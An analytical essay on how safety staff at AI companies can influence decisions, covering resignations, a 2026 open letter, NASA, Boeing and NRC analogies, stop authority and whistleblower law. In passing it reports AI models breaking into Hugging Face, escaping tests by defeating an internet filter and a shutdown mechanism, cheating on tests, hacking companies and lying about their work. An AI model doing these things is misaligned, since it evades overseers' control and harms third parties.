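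3 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 3 + 7q

This is less than 5 when q is below about 0.29, so a pause reduces the danger unless it is fairly likely to make the company lose its lead. If the rival's model had only a 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the pause would help as long as q was below about 0.67.

Short interruptions in 2026 do not seem to have changed the ranking of the leading companies much. Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models in June, but Axios reported that in mid-August Brockman still hoped to build a team that could move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in sales to businesses. OpenAI's pause that summer did not keep customers away from GPT-6 Astra. So q is probably low for a delay of a few weeks.

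These examples offer little evidence about a pause of a year or more, which Anthropic's old policy might have required if the company could not protect its models from hostile governments. A company that paused that long might well lose its lead. The risk of losing a lead is therefore a better reason to drop an open-ended promise than to refuse a safety team another month of tests.

The argument also wrongly treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's 2023 policy with their own, and Altman backed the call from Anthropic's leaders to slow down. One company's restraint can make it easier for others to follow, although a joint slowdown is much harder to carry out than to support publicly.

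Nearly every developer can name a rival that it considers less careful. If all of them accept this as a reason to keep training models, none will stop, even if each would prefer that everyone did. The same reasoning could justify much more. An executive could have used it to refuse Superalignment's requests for chips, because chips that a safety team uses are not available for the next product.

A promise to pause if competitors also pause would avoid part of this problem, but each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped. A law that bound every developer would address the problem more directly. Pulp mills accepted expensive pollution controls more easily when their competitors had to buy them too, and executives who say they would pause if their rivals also paused have little reason to oppose such a law.

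## Resignations and public warnings by AI safety staff

Safety staff who can't persuade their executives can take their concerns to the public or to a government, with or without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and David Robinson from OpenAI in October, each with a public warning.

### The July letter

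The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems do much of the research needed to build their successors. The signatories feared that models would then improve faster than people could learn to control them.

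Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers did not ask any company to slow down. They argued that society might later need to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

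*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list saved on the first day, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reports a total of 1,273 on July 30, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324.

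Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough calculation of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that first evening:

| Company | Share who had signed | Signatories | Staff, according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

The Google figure is probably too high, because some of the 199 worked in other parts of Google. None of the shares measures what safety staff think. The signatories included recruiters and salespeople as well as OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, and many employees may not have seen the letter before that evening.

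Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weak evidence that employees influenced their companies. Executives may have supported it because it did not yet require anything of them.

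Some signatories added blunter comments. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, wrote that the pace of AI pressed companies to cut corners on safety. The signatories also disagreed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, while Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly prepared attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good.

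The letter is good evidence that many employees want more than the law requires. But it concedes that no company can safely slow down alone, so its signatories evidently did not expect internal pressure to be enough.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon signed the July letter and resigned six weeks later, announcing his resignation on X on Tuesday, September 8, 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives the day as Monday, but the Associated Press report in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives Tuesday. Paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) dates the announcement to the evening of September 8, Pacific time.

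Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable, so he was not on the safety staff, although many reports treated his departure as a loss for safety.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. If he was right, OpenAI's staff did not aim high enough, while Anthropic's staff had the right aims but competition kept them from acting on those aims.

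He told Axios, in an interview published as *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had spent most of the three years at OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His resignation was therefore based on a prediction about Anthropic and did not expose an objection that executives had overruled.

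Coxon left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which a scandal at Anthropic could in theory have helped. But he criticised both companies, and a general slowdown might have made his OpenAI shares less valuable.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

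Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that concern increases with seniority. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods to "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

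Hubinger's 10 percent figure is a personal judgement, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that many serious researchers give much lower figures. Marks gave no data for his claim about seniority. Their statements that alignment research is inadequate are stronger evidence, because both men lead such research and had little to gain by saying so.

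Hubinger and Marks are safety staff in the strict sense, and they described a limit on how much any safety team can achieve. Even if executives agree to everything a team asks for, the team can't make a model safe if nobody yet knows how. The only remedy then is more time, which is the hardest thing to get from a company racing its competitors.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, and a David Robinson in its Safety Systems group also signed the July letter. He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, which other outlets reported on October 3, 2026. According to *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that its inevitable failures would do more harm as its models became more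 capable. He gave the example of OpenAI's failure to keep its AI from going rogue during tests.

He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was not achieving the care he thought necessary (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). His complaint, as reported, was about the company's general level of care rather than a particular launch that executives had refused to stop.

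Trial and error is a sensible way to develop software when mistakes do little harm, because it reveals faults that nobody predicted. It depends on developers surviving each mistake and learning enough from it to prevent the next. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach in July, but another of its models escaped in September. This supports Robinson's argument, though the second escape seems to have done less damage outside the company.

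He recommended the "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" used at nuclear power plants (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster. Aircraft designers follow a similar principle, which Boeing neglected when it let the 737 MAX's flight-control software rely on one sensor.

Redundant safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and independently, they fail together once in 10,000. If one weakness can defeat both, they may fail together almost once in 100. In September, OpenAI had two safeguards, an internet filter and a shutdown mechanism, and both failed. Unlike a reactor, an AI model can also search for ways around each safeguard.

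Robinson argued that AI companies don't know how to work this way "but other people do". That seems right about planning and backups but is less convincing about predicting failures, because engineers understand how a reactor behaves much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It had announced much of this before the essay appeared. On September 28, five days before the press reported Robinson's departure, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and proposed safety cases for training. His essay can't have caused these measures, though he may have argued for some of them while he worked there.

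### What followed the warnings

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times passage that notes the timing. A longer chronology makes it less likely that the resignation caused the call.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing and government power to block releases |
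| July 28 | "Pacing the Frontier" appears, with Amodei among its signatories |
| September 3 | The sponsors of state AI safety laws call recent incidents a "warning shot" |
| September 6 | A blog quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| October 3 | The press reports Robinson's resignation |
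| November | Amodei outlines new legislation |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced of the need to pace frontier development "over the last few months", and gave the speed of progress since the summer as his first reason. He had therefore mostly reached this view before Coxon resigned. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reached a similar view independently of the resignation. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

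Before Coxon left, lawmakers were also responding to the incidents. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cited reports of AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked real companies.

Coxon's resignation could still have affected when Amodei published and how strongly he wrote. According to paddo, Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," so he had clearly followed the controversy. An early draft of the essay would show how much of it he had written by September 8.

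In June, Dario Amodei wanted outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and the government to be able to block a release, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, evaluators to work inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

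The resignations can explain at most the difference between the June and November versions. Even that difference has other likely causes, including the July letter and the models that escaped during tests. The escapes are an especially plausible cause of the new focus on training, because they happened before any release.

AI companies' public statements also changed more than their schedules did. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's pause in late September followed another escape. If Amodei's proposals become law, they will raise the legal minimum for every developer, which would matter more than a short delay at one company. As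 of early December they were only proposals, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called them "regulatory capture", meaning they would serve the leading companies.

Hubinger and Marks wrote their statements in reply to Coxon's, so they probably would not have made them that week if he had not resigned. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Senator Bernie Sanders had cited Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development.

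### Why lists of departures mislead

Journalists often list several resignations together as evidence that AI companies are driving out their safety staff. Five public departures in 2026 show how different the cases can be:

| Person | Company | Work | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, February | Anthropic | Safety research | Several world crises, including but not limited to AI |
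| Zoë Hitzig, February | OpenAI | Research | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, March | OpenAI | Robotics and hardware | An agreement with the Pentagon |
| Jacob Coxon, September | Anthropic | Pretraining | A race towards superintelligence |
| David Robinson, October | OpenAI | Transparency about safety | Too little care |

Only Sharma and Robinson worked on safety. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Sharma wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", which might describe a conflict over safety. But he planned to study poetry, and Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his work at Anthropic and felt he had achieved what he hoped to there.

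Kalinowski's case is the clearest example of how such lists can mislead. She did not test models or build safeguards for them, and she objected to a military agreement. She also expressed "deep respect" for Altman and the team, according to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*. Her exit may have been an important act of conscience, but it is evidence of almost nothing about how OpenAI treats its safety staff. Counting her as a lost safety researcher overstates the number of such losses and misstates why she left.

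Even an accurate list of safety staff who left a company is hard to interpret without the size of the safety team and the departure rate among other employees. Twelve safety researchers leaving in a year is 40 percent of a team of 30 but 3 percent of a team of 400. A company that loses 40 percent of its safety staff and 10 percent of everyone else probably has a problem specific to safety, whereas one that loses 40 percent of both may just be a bad place to work.

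Gizmodo compared leading safety work at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. The comparison rests on frequent turnover in a small number of senior posts. There are no comparable public figures for ordinary safety staff, and the LinkedIn totals cover everyone from engineers to recruiters. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left, but he was a former employee and his estimate did not compare them with other staff.

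People who resign in public are an unrepresentative sample of safety staff. A researcher whose objections succeed has less reason to leave, and usually can't publish the details of an unreleased model. Others leave quietly because they want another job in the industry. Public resignations therefore probably make safety staff look less successful than they are, though they also leave out some failures.

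### Lost expertise and public pressure

When an employee resigns, the company loses their experience, and colleagues can be prompted to leave too. Coxon urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). If the most worried employees also resigned, their companies would face fewer internal objections at the next launch.

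The industry loses less when safety staff move to a competitor. In 2024, Fortune named eight researchers on the safety of advanced AI who had recently left OpenAI. Four of them signed the July 2026 letter, three from Anthropic (Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov) and one from Thinking Machines (John Schulman), so at least half of the eight were still working for AI developers two years later. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, was also at Anthropic. These moves may have helped Anthropic, but they did not help people using any model that OpenAI tested less well after the researchers left.

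Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Anthropic lost little safety expertise because he worked on pretraining. His posts had more than 115 million views within a day, Axios reported, and 169 million by September 13, according to paddo, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation drew in 2024. A safety researcher who resigns gives up more influence inside the company than Coxon did and can't count on a similar audience.

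The attention Coxon received did not depend on new information either. Gizmodo noted that he acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pointed out that others had given much the same warning before. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon did not explain what anyone should do about it. Robinson reached fewer people, as far as published figures show, but gave companies and regulators something specific to copy.

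A resignation probably achieves most when the company has already stopped listening to the person who leaves, because someone who could still have changed the next launch loses that influence by leaving. Coxon had not reported losing any particular argument at Anthropic, so it is hard to judge how much influence he gave up.

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and could still speak publicly. Their statements may also have carried more weight than Coxon's with people who know the field, because the two were still responsible for the work they called inadequate. But their chief executive largely agreed with them, and warning the public about a danger that one's executives deny takes more courage and probably more legal protection.

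## Authority to stop work and protection from dismissal

Four arrangements can give an objection force when executives would rather go ahead: legal protection, authority to stop work, a reporting line that bypasses the product's managers, and a formal route for disagreement. They support different conditions among the five a safety team must meet.

| Arrangement | How it works | Condition it supports |
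|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | Someone can hold a launch or training run until the objection is settled | The decision changes |
| Separate reporting line | People outside the product side set the team's budget, pay and promotion | Staff can afford to aim high, and the team keeps its position |
| Formal route for disagreement | A named person has to answer the objection | The warning reaches someone who can decide |
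| Protection from retaliation | Punishing an objector becomes risky for the company | Staff raise what they find, and keep their jobs |

None of the four helps a team find dangers in the first place, which takes skill, data and money. NASA's experience after Challenger shows how much that matters.

### NASA's safety office and the loss of Columbia

The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before Challenger's launch. At two NASA centres, safety staff worked for the organisations they were supposed to check. The Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety staff across the agency.

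NASA opened a headquarters safety office in 1986, but the office lacked much of that authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its 2003 report that the head of the office did not directly control safety work at NASA's centres. That work still depended on funding from the centres and programmes it oversaw, including the shuttle programme.

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers made three separate requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit so that they could judge the damage, but they never got a picture. The shuttle broke apart on its way home on February 1, killing all seven people on board.

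Safety staff attended the important meetings during the flight, but the Board described them as "present but passive". Engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without the photographs. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal of photographs wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers in charge.

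### What NASA's technical authorities have achieved

The Board wanted an independent body, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA eventually divided the job among three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, with chains of command separate from those of the programmes. An employee who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite the disagreement, or file a formal dissent, which can go up to the administrator.

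NASA tested the new system in June 2006, before the launch of the shuttle Discovery. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and chief safety officer Bryan O'Connor recommended against launching because more foam might come off the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

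Unlike the most senior officials in 1986, Griffin heard the objection directly from the people who held it. The technical authorities had fixed the problem of warnings not reaching the top of the organisation, but they did not make the final decision.

In February 2009 NASA managers postponed a shuttle launch because of an objection. Part of a valve had broken off during the previous flight, and engineers could not show that another fragment would be harmless. The launch was moved to March, after more tests. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts, although Boeing believed it was safe to carry them.

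The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia without the loss of a crew are only weak evidence that safety improved. NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68 percent. The decisions of 2009 and 2024 are better evidence, because managers accepted a delay or a public embarrassment when the danger was uncertain.

### Boeing after the 2020 law

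After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which concentrated on the Boeing employees who certify designs for the FAA. The FAA must now approve each of these employees and provide them with advisers from its own staff. A Boeing supervisor who interferes with the employees' certification work can face a civil penalty. The law also extended aviation's whistleblower protections to people who work for aircraft manufacturers.

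It also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety, and confusion among employees about how to report a concern. Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised representatives, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions about salaries and furloughs.

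In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million, roughly 0.005 percent of its 2024 revenue, for a series of alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the agency, a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the representative had found that it did not meet the standards. Congress had outlawed this kind of pressure about three years before the alleged violations.

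The case is also somewhat encouraging, because the representative judged the aircraft by the standards and the FAA learned of the pressure. Before the crashes, Boeing's representatives had either explained away their concerns about MCAS or kept them inside the company.

The law did little about badly built aircraft, because protecting the people who certify a design gives no authority to the people who see a defective aircraft leave the factory. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training, guidance and supervision of factory workers. Ed Pierson had made similar complaints in 2018.

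The FAA's response had more force than any of the internal reforms. It barred Boeing from making more than 38 of the aircraft a month and kept that limit until October 2025. The limit gave Boeing's executives a commercial reason to fix the factory, because they could not increase production until the FAA was satisfied.

### Formal disagreement at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, has one of the most developed routes for internal disagreement. An employee who objects to a draft decision can decline to endorse it, and the written objection then goes to the manager who has to sign. An employee who thinks an established position is wrong can file a differing professional opinion:

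1. The employee explains the disagreement, and what could happen if the agency is wrong, in writing.
2. Managers appoint a small panel of people who did not work on the decision. The employee can suggest one of them.
3. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and gives reasons.
4. The employee can appeal to a more senior official, usually the agency's executive director.

In a typical year, the agency's roughly 3,000 staff file only a handful of these opinions. This might be because colleagues settle most disputes earlier, or because employees expect trouble if they file. A 2018 internal NRC study of reprisals found that some people who had raised differing views believed that doing so had hurt them at work.

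Two well-known cases ended differently. In 1991 Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, challenged the rules on how much damage a reactor's steam generator tubes could have before the operator had to repair them. About nine years later, an expert committee reviewed the issue. It did not recommend dropping the rules but agreed that several of his concerns needed more work, and the NRC started a programme to address them. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the agency's chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its operator proved that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and then his appeal, in a process that took a little over a year.

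The NRC's process guarantees an answer but cannot halt operations, and the reactors in both cases kept running while the agency considered the objections. It would also be too slow for an AI company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November, so a year-long review would end after customers had moved to another model. A similar process for AI launches would need to give an answer within days or hold the launch until it did.

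### Who can block a launch at an AI company

Executives at OpenAI can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse their decision. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure under agreements that strengthened the committee's authority. Under these agreements, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, agreed not to sit on the company's own board.

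The committee can halt a launch even if it breaks no law. But its members are part-time directors who depend on others to tell them what is wrong with a model. There is no public record of the committee halting a launch over executives' objections, and OpenAI has not explained what part, if any, the committee had in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to approve a launch, so the officer could in effect block one by withholding approval. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the board. Anthropic had made Jared Kaplan the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He was also its chief science officer, so he was checking research that he helped to lead.

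| Who | Can they block a launch? | Who can overrule them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, it makes recommendations | Executives |
| OpenAI's executives | Yes | The board and its safety committee |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, even within the company's thresholds | Nobody in management |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, 2025 framework | Yes, by withholding approval | The framework named nobody, but the board could change it |
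| Ordinary safety staff at either company | No published power to do so | Managers |

OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026. Its safety staff now report through research, so the committee is their main way to bypass that reporting line.

Authority to stop work might have helped safety staff at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress discuss warnings from two OpenAI employees. According to the letter, the two told executives months before the breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, and OpenAI's version of the conversation might differ. If the account is right,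 executives overruled an accurate warning to keep to the schedule, much as Thiokol's managers overruled one to satisfy a customer.

### Proposals for internal audit and staff-triggered pauses

Directors can't use their authority if executives are their only source of information. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues that frontier developers need an internal audit function that reports to the board and checks whether the company's risk management works. He concedes that senior managers could capture the auditors, and that auditors help only if they are skilled enough to notice problems.

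*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) goes further, though its proposal is for a hypothetical project run by the US government. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause themselves, and a board of technical experts would have binding authority over the training of new models. A dissent channel would have to resolve each concern as well as record it. A surrogate would argue the employee's case, and the employee could stay anonymous. That would improve on an ordinary hotline, where an anonymous caller can't reply when a manager dismisses the concern.

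A company could copy most of this, but not the board's authority, which would come from Congress. A company that appoints its own directors can take away their power by changing its rules.

Requiring two employees to agree before pausing work can prevent most needless stops while missing very few real dangers, which addresses the usual objection that somebody will always be worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test produces a harmless anomaly and each of ten employees has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a danger. The chance of a needless stop is 65 percent if any one of them can stop the run and 26 percent if two must agree. If the danger is real and each employee has a 50 percent chance of recognising it, the chance of a stop is 99.9 percent if one person is enough and 98.9 percent if two must agree. These figures assume that the ten judge independently, which colleagues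 who talk to each other rarely do.

### From exit agreements to whistleblower laws

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, the shares he expected to lose made up 85 percent of his family's net worth. After journalists exposed the terms, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI also released former employees from the agreements and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

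In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law deals mainly with illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

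- no agreements that forbid criticism of risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against employees who go public after other routes have failed

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline run by the company falls well short of the second principle. US senators then asked OpenAI whether it followed the strict rules against retaliation that it imposed on its suppliers. Later that year OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which tells employees where to report problems, forbids retaliation for good-faith reports, and confirms that confidentiality agreements do not stop employees from going to a government agency.

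California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief directors every quarter.

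The AI Act extended the EU's general whistleblower directive to cover violations of the Act from August 2026. The directive protects contractors and former employees as well as staff. It also protects public disclosure in some cases, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

| Law | Protected recipients | Does lawful but dangerous conduct count? |
|---|---|---|
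| California's general whistleblower law | Government, superiors, colleagues able to investigate | No, the employee must reasonably believe that someone broke a law |
| SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues able to investigate | Yes, if it poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, and the public in limited cases | Partly: the report must concern a breach, but failing to mitigate a systemic risk can be one |

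SB 53 therefore addresses the main complaint in the 2024 letter, but only for the most serious dangers. A researcher who told the attorney general that a model like GPT-6.1 Astra lied about its work would probably have no protection, because such lies fall far short of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. The law also excludes employees whose work is unrelated to these risks. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified even if he had taken his warning to the state.

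The European law is broader, but it is uncertain how much it would help someone working in San Francisco. None of the American provisions in the table covers disclosures to journalists or outside safety organisations.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

That gap became important around October 1, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

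OpenAI said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It has not published the evidence or identified the information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

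The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that the design of the Astra model might make it harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ:

| Researcher | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR |
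| Wang | OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, which it had granted for recruiting; Wang had asked for its removal and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |
| Balesni | The three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests; the letter adds that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material |

According to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspected leak of model designs. The phone check seems to favour the company, because someone leaking secrets would use disappearing messages, but many security-minded people use them for everything. The setting also deletes messages that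 could have cleared the researchers.

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a problem inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock also thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. Companies have secrets worth keeping, and a design that helps a competitor or a hostile government could be dangerous.

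The researchers may have a better argument if they also raised concerns internally. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A genuine breach of confidentiality rules could meet that standard, especially if OpenAI has dismissed others for similar breaches.

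The fairest test of the two accounts would be to compare this case with how OpenAI treated engineers outside the safety team who shared similar material. OpenAI's explanation would be much more believable if it had dismissed them too, and the researchers' suspicion would be stronger if it had only warned them. To make the comparison, an outside reviewer would need to see the material and OpenAI's records of past cases.

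OpenAI's history doesn't settle whether the company dismisses safety staff for raising concerns. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about poor security, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. In January 2026 the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, over an allegation of sex discrimination that she denies (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*). In each case the company gave a reason unrelated to safety concerns, as employers usually do whether they are retaliating or have a good reason for the dismissal.

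The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". If employees can't tell which conversations are permitted, the cautious ones will avoid even some that OpenAI wants. A written list of what staff may share with approved evaluators would take little effort and would protect both the company and its staff.

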